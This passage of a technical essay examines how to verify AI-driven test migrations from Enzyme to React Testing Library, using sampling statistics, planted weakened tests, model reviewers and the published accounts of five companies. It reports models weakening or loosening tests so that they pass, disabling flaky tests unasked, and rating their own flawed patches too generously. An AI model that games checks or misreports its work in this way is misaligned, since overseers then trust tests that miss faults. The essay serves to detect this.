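test('the count never goes below zero', () => {
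  const wrapper = mount(<Cart initialCount={0} onChange={jest.fn()} />);
  wrapper.find('button').simulate('click');
  expect(wrapper.find('p').exists()).toBe(true);
});
```

The cart doesn't prevent the count from going below zero, so the page shows "-1 items" after the click. The test still passes because it only checks that the paragraph exists. An exact RTL translation would also pass, with the same number of assertions and the same coverage, and would miss the same wrong numbers. Mechanical comparisons would correctly show no difference between the two tests. But anyone who reads the test's name will see that the assertion doesn't check what the name describes, and may then notice that the cart is broken.

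The migration hasn't weakened this test, so it shouldn't count as a defect in the sample. It is simplest to port the test unchanged, record the problem, and later correct the cart and the test together. If the model changed the test during the migration to expect "0 items", the test would fail on the present code, and a retry loop would push the model to loosen it again.

When a test's name doesn't explain an assertion, the version history may. This command lists the commits that added or removed a particular check:

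```sh
git log -S'toHaveBeenCalledWith(2)' -- src/Cart.test.jsx
```

If the commit that added an assertion has the message "Fix wrong number of items at checkout", the assertion guards against a bug that has already happened. A reviewer who knows this won't let the model drop the assertion as an implementation detail.

Readers can also easily miss a single changed word or a missing `await` in code that is supposed to be the same. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes a model that changed a `break` to a `continue` while moving a block of code from one file to another. This turned an error-logging statement into an infinite loop and crashed the system. A commenter on the post was surprised that the team had relied on manual review to check the change. It is even harder to tell from the text whether a query finds any elements. Teams should therefore run the mechanical comparisons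 first, so that reviewers can spend their time on questions of meaning.

### How many files to read

Suppose a model weakened tests in 35 of 3,500 files, or 1%. If a team reads ten files chosen at random, the chance that none contains a weakened test is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The team should therefore expect to find nothing wrong whether the model weakened tests in 35 files or in none.

In general, if a share p of the files is weakened, the chance that n random files include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the formula used earlier for parallel runs, with files in place of faults. Setting it to 5% and solving for n gives the number of files to read:

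n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Files to read, with no defects found | Weakened files among 3,500 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 350 |
| 5% | 59 | 175 |
| 2% | 149 | 70 |
| 1% | 299 | 35 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 17 or 18 |

If a random sample of 59 files contains no weakened ones, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the migrated files are weakened. A clean sample of 299 lowers that limit to 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a sample of that size would include a weakened file at least 95% of the time. Even after 299 clean files, more than 30 of the unread files could be weakened.

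The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the suite. For 3,500 files, the exact number needed to rule out 35 weakened ones is 286, which is close to the formula's result. But in a project with only 300 test files, a reviewer would need to read 189 of them to rule out three weakened ones.

The table also assumes that reviewers notice every weakened test. If 1% of files contain a weakened test and reviewers notice only 70% of them, a randomly chosen file has a 0.7% chance of leading to a finding, and the required sample rises from 299 files to about 427. At 15 minutes per file, reading them takes 107 hours instead of 75.

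Reviewers may well find a weakened file. One among 299 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. Correcting those files doesn't lower the limit, because it still applies to the files nobody has read. The team also can't keep adding files to the sample until the last 299 happen to be clean. It needs a new random sample to claim a lower rate after finding the cause and correcting it across the whole suite.

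A team could also sample individual tests instead of files. If each file has 12 tests, the suite has 42,000, and reading 299 of them takes much less time than reading 299 files. But a limit of 1% then allows 420 weakened tests, which could be spread over several hundred files.

### Why convenient files don't support a bound

These numbers hold only if every file has the same chance of being selected. Reviewers who choose their own files tend to read short ones, familiar ones, or the ones the model finished first. Suppose all 35 weakened files are among 500 hard ones that took the model many attempts. A reviewer who reads 299 of the other 3,000 will find none of them, and the 1% limit will not apply to the hard files.

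Files that engineers used to develop the prompt are an even worse choice, because the engineers revised the prompt until those files migrated well. A small sample can also miss weakened files. If the migration weakened 1% of files, a random sample of nine, the number in Slack's evaluation, would include no weakened file 91% of the time.

Drawing a random sample takes one line:

```sh
git ls-files '*.test.jsx' | shuf -n 299 > review-sample.txt
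```

The team should draw the sample after the last edit to the tests and save the list of files, so that nobody can quietly swap an awkward file for an easier one. If reviewers can't decide whether a file is faithful, they should count it as weakened when they calculate the limit on how many files were weakened, because leaving it out would remove the kind of file most likely to have a problem.

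### Reading more where trouble is likely

Random samples are good for estimating how many migrated files have weakened tests but inefficient for finding those files. If 1% of the files are weakened, a team that reads 300 at random will find about three. It will usually find more by reading files with warning signs, such as a pass after many attempts, new mocks or fewer assertions run than before.

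A program could also sort assertions by form, using the categories that Banik and colleagues used for agents' tests, and flag each file in which a comparison of values has turned into a check that something exists. Many of these flags will be false alarms after a move to RTL, where `getByText('2 items')` followed by `toBeInTheDocument()` looks like an existence check but compares the whole text.

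To keep an estimate for the whole suite, the team divides the files into groups and samples each group at random. Here is an invented result:

| Group | Files | Files read | Weakened files found | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With warning signs | 500 | 200 | 12 | 30 |
| All others | 3,000 | 100 | 1 | 30 |

An estimated 60 of the suite's 3,500 files, or 1.7%, were weakened. Dividing the 13 defects by the 300 files read would give 4.3%, which is far too high because the team read 40% of the files with warning signs and only 3% of the others. Reading a random sample of 300 files would have turned up about five defects.

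The drawback is a vague estimate for the larger group. One defect in 100 files is compatible with a true rate of over 5%, which would mean about 160 weakened files among those 3,000. In this example, the team would do well to read the remaining 300 files with warning signs first, where it can expect to find about 18 more defects. If it then needs a better estimate for the other files, it can enlarge their random sample.

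### Measuring what reviewers miss

The 70% detection rate used above was an assumption, but a team can measure its own. Someone outside the review picks 40 migrated tests known to be faithful, weakens each one, and mixes them into the files to be read. If the reviewers find 28 of the 40, their detection rate is 70%. With 40 planted tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%, so the number of clean files needed to rule out a 1% rate is between about 360 and 550.

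The planted tests must resemble real weakened tests, or the measured detection rate will be misleading. Each one should pass on the present code but miss a fault that the original test catches. The set should include different kinds of weakening, such as checking that a callback was called but not the value it received, replacing the real `total` function with a mock, or checking that the wrong text is absent. If the planted tests just have empty bodies, reviewers will find nearly all of them and the rate will look too high. Reviewers who know about the exercise may also read more carefully than usual, which has the same effect. The planted tests belong on a separate branch so that nobody merges them by mistake.

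Microsoft (2026) describes a similar way to test automated checks for unused code. Someone adds an unused import and runs the linter to see whether it reports the import. The guidance also asks for cases that the tool should leave alone, such as a folder of generated code. A review needs cases like these too, for example two old tests correctly merged into one, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every file would score 100%.

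Two people who read the same files separately can also estimate how many weakened tests they both missed. Suppose one finds 14, the other finds 12, and 8 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 12, which suggests that the first reviewer catches about 67% of weakened tests. The estimated total is therefore 14 / (8/12) = 21. Together they found 18, so they probably both missed about three. This estimate is too low if some weakened tests are hard for anyone to spot.

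Reviewers will also disagree about what they see. In the study by Banik and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labeled 384 changes to test files. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They were only sorting assertions by form, and judging whether a new test keeps the intent of an old one leaves more room for disagreement. It therefore makes sense for two people to read some of the same files and discuss their differences before they read the rest.

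### Using a model as a reviewer

A language model can read all 3,500 files, which would make sampling unnecessary if it caught enough errors. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a model that judges each proposed change after the build and tests have passed. Spotify added it because some agents made changes nobody had asked for, such as disabling flaky tests.

The available evidence on such reviewers comes from related tasks and older models. In the closest match, *D3-Gym* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored newly written checking scripts against reference scripts on a five-point scale, much as a reviewer compares a new test with an old one. One of the researchers also scored 20 of the scripts. The two gave the same score 85% of the time and were within one point of each other 98% of the time. Exact agreement was lowest, at 80%, on thresholds and tolerances, which decide how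 strict a check is. This is some reason to be cautious about loosened assertions, but 20 scripts scored by one person are weak evidence.

*Evaluating LLM's Effectiveness in Detecting and Correcting Test Smells* (Santana, Santos Junior et al., 2025) tested three models on detecting "test smells", habits that make tests hard to understand or maintain, such as putting many unexplained assertions in one test. Half of the examples had the smell in question, according to existing detection tools, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right on 74% of the Python examples and 80% of the Java ones. In a comparison of prompts, the share of smells detected ranged from 52% to 77%. Current models would presumably do much better, and most test smells don't weaken a test. But the spread between prompts is a good reason to try several before relying on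 one.

Models can also judge code by its appearance. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) had agents reproduce code from research papers and compared three ways of grading the results. Unit tests were the most accurate, followed by people and then model judges, partly because the model judges looked for similarity to the reference solution and could reject correct code written differently. In a test migration, judging by similarity can mean accepting a weaker test or rejecting an equivalent one. `toHaveBeenCalled()` looks much like the assertion it replaces but checks less. `getByRole('button', { name: 'Remove' })` looks nothing like an old check that the button exists, but it also fails if the button is missing.

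A team that wants to rely on a model reviewer should measure it with planted tests, as it would a human reviewer. Comparing the model's verdicts with people's is also useful, but *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) questions the usual practice of pooling several people's labels and reporting how often the model agrees with the result. It proposes separating the items people agreed on from those they didn't, and comparing the model with an individual person in each group. Its summary score is 0 for a model that answers at random and 1 for a model that agrees with people as much as they agree with one another. A model that agrees with people 75% of the time would be a poor reviewer of files on which people almost always agree, but a good reviewer of files on which they often differ.

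The form of the request probably matters as well. For refactoring tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues combined regression tests with a list of specific criteria, 17 per task on average, and required a solution to meet all the mandatory ones. Useful questions for a migration include:

- Does every old assertion have a counterpart?
- Does the new file contain an expected value that the old one doesn't?
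- Does a new mock replace code that the old test ran?
- Which fault would the old test catch and the new one miss?

The last question is the most valuable because the team can check the answer by running both tests on the proposed fault. If the model answers that there is no such fault, the team can't check the answer this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes a related approach for compiler tests, in which the model judge is given the compiler's output and the test results. A model reviewing a migration could likewise be given the test counts, the coverage differences and the list of mutants that only the old test kills.

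A reviewing model also shouldn't write the planted tests used to measure it, because its detection rate on its own tests might not carry over to other mistakes. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), an experiment in which a model criticizes and strengthens tests, creates its faults with fixed rules so that they don't depend on any model under test.

### When a model reviews its own work

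Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, give a good reason not to ask a model at the end of a session whether its migration is faithful, even though this is the easiest way to get a review. They had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in its next response, or in a new conversation that presented the patch as a user's submission. They compared the ratings with the results of each project's tests.

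When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it rated a correct patch higher than an incorrect one about 99% of the time (an AUROC of 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the response after the one containing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response, mainly because it rated incorrect patches more generously. In another setting, the researchers planted comments that led the models to write insecure code. A model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier work. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help.

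Telling a model in a new conversation who wrote the patch made little difference. The average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the same model, another model or nobody. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own turns of the conversation. A team can therefore avoid most of the bias, even with the same model, by providing the old test, the new test and the component in a new conversation.

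When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as its own. A model that reviews its own migration in the same session could therefore do well on planted tests that a person wrote and still be too lenient with tests it weakened itself. To measure that leniency, the team would need tests that the model weakened during the session.

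Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short conversations, and the ten models they tested are older than the current ones. They don't know how large the effect would be in a session that lasts for hours. Starting a new conversation also doesn't change what the model learned in training. If the model converted "2 items" to `/2 items/i` because it treats the two as equivalent, it may well approve the change when reviewing it.

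### Finding a missing check after a rewrite

A reviewer, human or not, also has to notice what the migration dropped. When code has only moved, a missing line stands out because everything around it is the same. A migration from Enzyme to RTL is closer to a full rewrite, so the reviewer has to work out what each old assertion checked and then look for the same check in a different form.

The matching table may help a model with this, because the model can look for one counterpart at a time instead of comparing two whole files. A team can test this by giving the model the table for only a random half of the planted tests. In this trial, the table should list the old assertions but leave their counterparts blank, since a row already marked "lost" would reveal the answer.

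## What companies have reported about their migrations

Airbnb, Slack, Salesforce, Asana and HubSpot have each published an account of a large test migration. None of them has published the old and new tests, so outsiders have to judge the results from the checks each company describes. The accounts also have other purposes. Salesforce sells the AI platform it used, Asana wrote its post as part of a partnership with OpenAI, and Airbnb's post ends with a link to its job openings. These purposes are no reason to distrust the figures, but companies are more likely to write about migrations that went well. Uber, a rare exception, briefly mentioned that its attempt with generative AI failed.

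The sizes of these migrations are hard to compare because Airbnb and Asana count files while the others count tests. In one part of Slack's suite, 338 files contained about 2,300 tests, or roughly 7 per file. At that rate, Airbnb's 3,500 files would contain about 24,000 tests.

### Airbnb

Airbnb adopted React Testing Library for all new component tests in 2020 but still had thousands of Enzyme files. According to Covey-Brandt, it couldn't delete them because an analysis showed that this would leave significant gaps in code coverage. In mid-2023, a hackathon team showed that language models could convert hundreds of files in a few days. Airbnb built the full system in 2024 and described it in March 2025.

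The model first rewrote each file's Enzyme code for RTL. The file then had to pass its Jest tests, followed by the linter and the TypeScript compiler, which checks that the code uses each value in a way its type allows. Prompts could eventually contain up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), including as many as 50 related files. The first bulk run took four hours and finished 75% of the files. Further tuning and retries raised the share to 97%.

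Covey-Brandt writes that Airbnb replaced Enzyme "while maintaining original test intent and our overall code coverage". Airbnb must have measured coverage, since it had analyzed how deleting the files would affect it, but Covey-Brandt gives no figures. The word "overall" suggests a total for the whole codebase, which can stay the same even if some parts lose coverage.

Covey-Brandt doesn't describe a way to check intent, and the automated steps can't check it. The linter and the compiler would accept either `toHaveBeenCalled()` or `toHaveBeenCalledWith(2)`. The status comment in each file counted only the new tests, so if the old file had 12 tests and the new one had 10, the comment would still report complete success once all 10 passed.

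*AI-Accelerated Migrations* (Covey-Brandt, 2025), a set of slides from a later talk, divides the work into four developer-weeks for the migration and two more for code review, which the earlier post didn't mention. If two developer-weeks means 80 hours, and reviewers looked at all 3,400 files (the slides' figure), they spent an average of 85 seconds on each. That is long enough to notice a skipped test or an absurd expected value, but not to compare every assertion with its original. The average may be higher if the teams that owned the tests also did reviews that Airbnb didn't count.

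The slides also show that a script checked whether each file passed, and that it always ran after the model had finished. Airbnb therefore didn't depend on the model's own reports, which removes one of the simplest ways a passing result can be false. After each round of prompt tuning, the engineers "banked" the files that passed and continued with the rest. If an early prompt led the model to write loose assertions, correcting the prompt later would not change the files that had already passed.

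Airbnb's account is good evidence that the new tests ran and passed on the existing code, and that people looked at them at least briefly. The claim about intent may be true, but the only evidence for it is Airbnb's own statement.

### Slack

Slack's 2024 account describes an early attempt with Claude 2.1, a model far weaker than current ones. The account is still useful because Slack published its full prompt and two measurements of the results.

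For one measurement, Slack had both the model and its developers convert nine test files, of which three were easy, three medium and three complex. Using the developers' work as the standard, Slack graded imports, rendering methods, program logic and assertions, and judged that the model had converted 80% of the content accurately. Slack doesn't say how many of the mistakes were in assertions, where tests could pass despite them, and a developer's conversion can also be weaker than the Enzyme original. None of the other four companies reports comparing a model's assertions with a reference.

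The other measurement covered about 2,300 tests in 338 files. About 500 of the tests, or 22%, ran and passed after the automatic conversion. Slack described this as a 22% saving in developer time. That estimate would be right only if every test took the same time to convert by hand and a passing test needed no further work. The tests that passed were probably the easier ones, and people checked all the generated code before merging it.

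Developers must have completed most of the other 78%, though some of those tests may have needed only a corrected import. Slack's final suite is therefore mainly the work of people who started from a model's drafts, which makes it a poor example of an automatic migration. But the review was probably more thorough than Airbnb's, since a developer has to read a file to repair it. The files that needed no repair are more of a concern. Slack's nightly jobs sorted files by the share of tests that passed, and developers had the least reason to study those with the highest share.

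### Salesforce

Salesforce moved 57,000 tests from a framework it calls xUnit to Jest. The old tests covered components built with Aura, an older Salesforce technology for web pages. Patnaik, Mungamuri and Bhandari report in *Need for AI Speed* (July 2025) that the work took nine months, compared with an estimated six years by hand. Specialized agents worked on each file in sequence, one correcting syntax, another correcting types, and others rewriting assertions and references.

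Salesforce describes more checks than any of the other companies:

- The team kept all the original xUnit files, so that it could compare old and new tests at any point.
- A dedicated engineer reviewed the generated tests for accuracy and for whether their behavior matched the originals.
- The team that built the tools validated each converted test, and the teams that owned the tests could check them again.
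- For two months, both suites ran on every deployment.

The parallel run is the most valuable of these. Patnaik and colleagues write that it caught "edge cases that initially escaped review", which shows that review alone had not been enough. But they don't say how many cases there were or what they looked like. An edge case could be a fault that only the old tests caught, or a new test that failed for no good reason. They also don't say how many faults the xUnit suite caught in those two months, which we would need to know to estimate how many the Jest suite might miss.

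Salesforce offers a pass rate of 99.9% as validation. If this was the result on the current code, about 57 of the 57,000 tests failed and the rest matched the code's existing behavior. If it was an average over the deployments in the parallel run, it mostly shows that few deployments broke anything the tests could detect. A suite should fail on a faulty deployment, so a higher pass rate isn't necessarily better. The few failures would be more informative than the passes, particularly if Salesforce listed those on which the two suites disagreed.

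It is also unclear how the migration reached 99.9%. The first conversion covered about 75% of the tests, of which roughly 64% passed. Retries and a little manual work raised the share converted to 95% and the share of those passing to 78%. (Patnaik and colleagues call the 95% "coverage", but they appear to mean the share of tests converted, not the share of production code that the tests run.) Around 12,000 converted tests were still failing. Engineers converted the last 5% of the suite individually, but that accounts for fewer than 3,000 tests. Patnaik and colleagues say little about how the other 12,000 came to pass, which matters because some of their assertions may have become looser on the way.

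It is also unclear how closely the dedicated engineer could read the tests. One person working full time for nine months would have had about 100 seconds for each of the 57,000. If the engineer read only some of them, it would help to know how many and how they were chosen. Even so, Salesforce disclosed the strongest evidence of the five cases, and because the team kept the old tests, it may still be able to run both suites on the same faulty code.

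### Asana

Asana's migration is the most recent and the most automated. Dan Ubilla, who leads developer productivity at Asana, told Gergely that the company began with more than 4,000 Enzyme files. Starting in 2024, it used language models to help migrate about 25% of them, choosing the files that were easiest to migrate or that developers updated most often. In 2026, up to four Codex agents working in parallel migrated the remaining files, more than 3,000, within two calendar weeks for about $12,000 in model use and infrastructure.

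The agents could use type checks, linting, tests and the CI server to find mistakes, and OpenAI reports that an engineer reviewed every proposed change. Asana puts the total engineering time at a week and a half. If that includes the review, the engineer had at most about 72 seconds per file, which is close to the estimate for Airbnb. A review at this speed is probably a check for obvious problems, however capable the engineer.

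Asana's definition of done was "no more Enzyme", which establishes that the old framework is gone. Asana also reports that the work "improved test coverage, fixed poor tests, and cleaned up legacy testing infrastructure". It gives no coverage figures, though it probably has them, because the earlier phase included work on measuring coverage. The move to RTL could also have raised coverage by itself, even if the assertions were no better.

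The claim that the agents fixed poor tests is harder to assess. Fixing a poor test means changing what it checks, so a reviewer has to decide whether each change was an improvement. Asana gives no examples of these fixes, but it does say that the agents copied awkward patterns from the codebase as well as good ones, so loose assertions in the existing RTL tests could have spread to the new ones.

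The English post makes the statement about coverage when explaining what Asana's $6 million estimate for doing the work by hand would have paid for. The version on Asana's Dutch site, *We zijn in 2 weken van Enzyme overgestapt*, which is mostly in English, instead bases the $6 million on three engineers working for five years and doesn't mention coverage. Ubilla gave Gergely a third explanation, the estimated time per file multiplied by the number of files. Coverage may still have improved, but a remark that appears in only one explanation of a cost estimate is weak evidence about the quality of the tests.

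### HubSpot

HubSpot did its migration almost entirely by hand. Between August 2022 and February 2025, its engineers replaced more than 76,000 Enzyme tests in over 500 packages, peaking at more than 4,000 a month. For the heaviest users of Enzyme, one or two members of the testing team and one or two members of the product team spent a week or two only migrating tests.

HubSpot gives two reasons for not switching to AI. The migration already had momentum by the time the tools were widely available. HubSpot also wanted to rethink how it tested its products, and doubted that an AI-assisted migration would push it "in the right direction". It expected AI to make the migration faster but wasn't confident of being as happy with the results. This worry is reasonable, since HubSpot would have had no use for a faithful translation of a test it no longer wanted.

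HubSpot has since become more favorable to AI. If it started today, it would use rule-based rewrites and agents for simple component tests. It remains unconvinced that they suit complex integration tests, which check several parts of a program together and are the kind it prefers. HubSpot reports no trial of an AI-assisted Enzyme migration, so its doubts rest on the judgement of experienced engineers rather than on measurements.

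HubSpot discloses even less about how it checked its new tests than the companies that used language models. It tracked progress by the number of calls to Enzyme while the tests ran, which falls whether an engineer replaces a test or deletes it. HubSpot says its teams now ship "more confidently", but gives no coverage figures or comparison of faults caught. The engineers knew the products whose tests they rewrote, and may well have worked carefully. But migrations done by engineers can also lack published evidence, and without it HubSpot's suite can't serve as a standard of quality for the others.

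### The disclosed checks compared

The table lists what each company has said publicly. "Not disclosed" means the company hasn't said whether it did the check.

| | Airbnb | Slack | Salesforce | Asana | HubSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing run | every file had to pass | about 500 of 2,300 tests passed after automatic conversion | 99.9% pass rate | agents ran the tests, no final result given | not disclosed |
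| Counts, old against new | new tests only | model told to keep the number, result not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Coverage | "maintained", no figures | not disclosed | not disclosed | "improved", no figures | not disclosed |
| Faults compared | not disclosed | not disclosed | only those that arose in the parallel run, no figures | not disclosed | not disclosed |
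| Sample read | about two developer-weeks of review | nine files graded, all generated code checked before merging | a dedicated reviewer, number of tests not given | every change reviewed | not disclosed |
| Parallel run | not disclosed | not disclosed | two months | not disclosed | not disclosed |

Four of the five companies report some human review, but none says how many weakened tests the reviewers found. If a team reads 3,000 migrated files and finds no problems, outsiders can't tell whether the migration was excellent or the reviewers were careless. Reporting that reviewers corrected 40 loose assertions, for example, would make the review more credible, even though the migration would look less impressive.

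The row for faults contains the least evidence, although deliberately breaking code to check its tests is an established idea. In a 2026 guide to moving production code from one programming language to another, Anthropic recommends first rewriting the tests so that they can run on both versions. It advises using separate agents to confirm that the rewritten tests "don't weaken the assertions", then running the tests on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail. This is close to what a test migration needs, but neither of the two ports in the guide is an example of the full procedure. Bun already had tests in a third language, and the other port, from Python to TypeScript, relied mainly on comparing the two programs' output in seven realistic scenarios.

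### How the claims changed in retelling

Claims about these migrations have tended to grow as others repeated them. Slack's 80% referred to the content of nine selected files. In the headline of InfoQ's *Slack Combines ASTs with Large Language Models* (2024), this became the automatic conversion of "80% of 15,000 Unit Tests", or 12,000 tests. Slack reported that about 500 tests, in a set of 2,300, were converted and passing. The abstract of a Slack engineer's QCon talk in November 2024 also mentions an "80% conversion success rate" but omits that it came from nine files.

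Airbnb's claim changed less when others repeated it. InfoQ's *How Airbnb Used LLMs to Accelerate Test Migration* repeats that the migration preserved test intent and code coverage, but it presents this as part of the result, omits the word "overall" and adds no evidence. Gergely's heading refers to 3,500 tests, although the text below it correctly says 3,500 test files. Three articles that repeat Covey-Brandt's statement count as one piece of evidence, so each number is worth tracing to the company's own account and checking for what it is a percentage of.

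### Later reports of missed faults

None of the companies' accounts describes a bug that reached users because a migrated test had stopped checking for it. The teams have since spoken mostly about speed and process. The description of InfoQ's *Using AI Code Generation to Migrate 20000 Tests* (2025), an interview with Slack engineer Sergii Gorbachov, gives a final figure of 20,000 tests in 10 months and says that AI alone was insufficient and needed human oversight. LeadDev's *AI-accelerated migrations at scale* (2025), the announcement of Covey-Brandt's talk, lists "review bottlenecks" among the new challenges at Airbnb. The talk's slides add that Airbnb has completed 12 more migrations with AI, across a million lines of code, but they contain no data on coverage or faults. Ubilla's reply to Gergely explained the history and cost of Asana's migration but did not discuss the quality of the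 new tests.

The absence of reported faults is only slightly reassuring. When Bun's production code moved to Rust, 19 regressions were found after the merge because the program behaved differently. A weakened test doesn't change the product, so it matters only if somebody later introduces a fault that the old test would have caught. Even then, the bug looks like any other. To connect it to the migration, an engineer would have to find the deleted Enzyme test and run it on the faulty code. Few teams have reason to do this while fixing a bug, and fewer would publish the result. Asana's account also appeared soon after its migration, which left little time for such faults to occur.

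A company could look for bugs that its old tests would have caught by running those tests on each faulty version its users reported in the year after the migration. If an old test fails where the new suite passed, the migration lost a check that would have detected the bug. Salesforce is well placed to try this because it kept its original tests, and the others can probably recover theirs from version history.

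### What an outsider can conclude from a public statement

A public statement usually establishes that a migration took place, roughly how long it took and which checks the company chose to mention. Specific numbers deserve more trust than general descriptions because a false number is easier to expose. An employee could find out whether Asana spent $12,000 or $120,000, but showing that Airbnb had failed to maintain "original test intent" would probably require first agreeing on what the phrase means.

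An outsider can also estimate figures such as the 85 seconds per file at Airbnb and the 12,000 unexplained tests at Salesforce. Such estimates can show that a check was probably less thorough than its description suggests and can raise questions for the company, but they can't show that the tests are bad.

A company could make its statement much stronger by adding one sentence on how many real faults the migrated suite missed. Suppose Salesforce had written that the xUnit suite caught 130 real faults during the parallel run and the Jest suite missed 2 of them. In this invented example, the Jest suite missed 1.5% of the faults, and its underlying miss rate would probably be below 5% for faults of the kind that arose in those two months. Readers would still have to trust the company, but they would be trusting it about a specific figure. Without such a figure, a statement that tests pass and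 intent was preserved supports only the claim that tests pass.

### What a test log adds

An outsider can check the passing result against a log of the final run, which gives the name and result of each test, the number skipped, and ideally the exact version of the code. With a log of the old suite as well, the outsider can match test names across the two logs and list the tests that disappeared or are now skipped. For Airbnb, this comparison would show whether any of the 3,500 files lost tests during the migration, which the status comments alone can't show.

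Jest can also record how long each test takes. A test that took 200 milliseconds under Enzyme and takes less than one under RTL may no longer render the component, so it is worth asking about. A long running time doesn't show that a test is sound, because a test can render a whole page slowly and check nothing on it.

Ordinary logs don't contain the assertions, so an outsider can't tell from them which tests have become looser, even if the company also counted the assertions that ran.

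Logs from a parallel run are far more informative, because they contain results on many versions of the code, some of them faulty. Someone with Salesforce's logs could list every deployment on which an xUnit test failed and its Jest replacement passed. An engineer would have to explain each case, since the old test may have failed even though the code was correct. But the list would give an upper limit on how much fault detection was lost in that period, and compiling it would not require access to Salesforce's code.

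### What the full repository adds

Someone with the full repository and its history can do nearly all the checks the company could, including running the old and new tests on the same faulty code. Even reading a random sample of 59 files would reveal more about the tests than any of the five published accounts. At 15 minutes per file, that would take about 15 hours, and an auditor or a prospective buyer of the company could spend that long.

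An outsider with access to the code may still need the company's help to get the old test suite to pass. Old tests often depend on packages from a company's private servers, on internal services or on a particular browser setup. HubSpot runs its frontend tests in a real browser instead of the simulated one that many projects use.

None of the five companies has made its repository public. Slack published a version of its conversion tool in October 2024, so anyone can run it on their own Enzyme tests and examine the output. That output depends on the model and the tests used, so it can't show what Slack's developers merged. Open-source projects are better subjects for outside study because their history is public. Researchers could, for example, compare Ant Design's tests from before and after its move away from Enzyme.

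Even the full repository may not record which losses in fault detection were deliberate. An outsider can list the faults that only the old tests catch, and commit messages or review comments may explain why the new tests miss some of them. The outsider has to ask the team about the rest. HubSpot decided that tens of thousands of its old tests no longer applied, so its list could be very long, and some of the engineers who made those decisions may have left.
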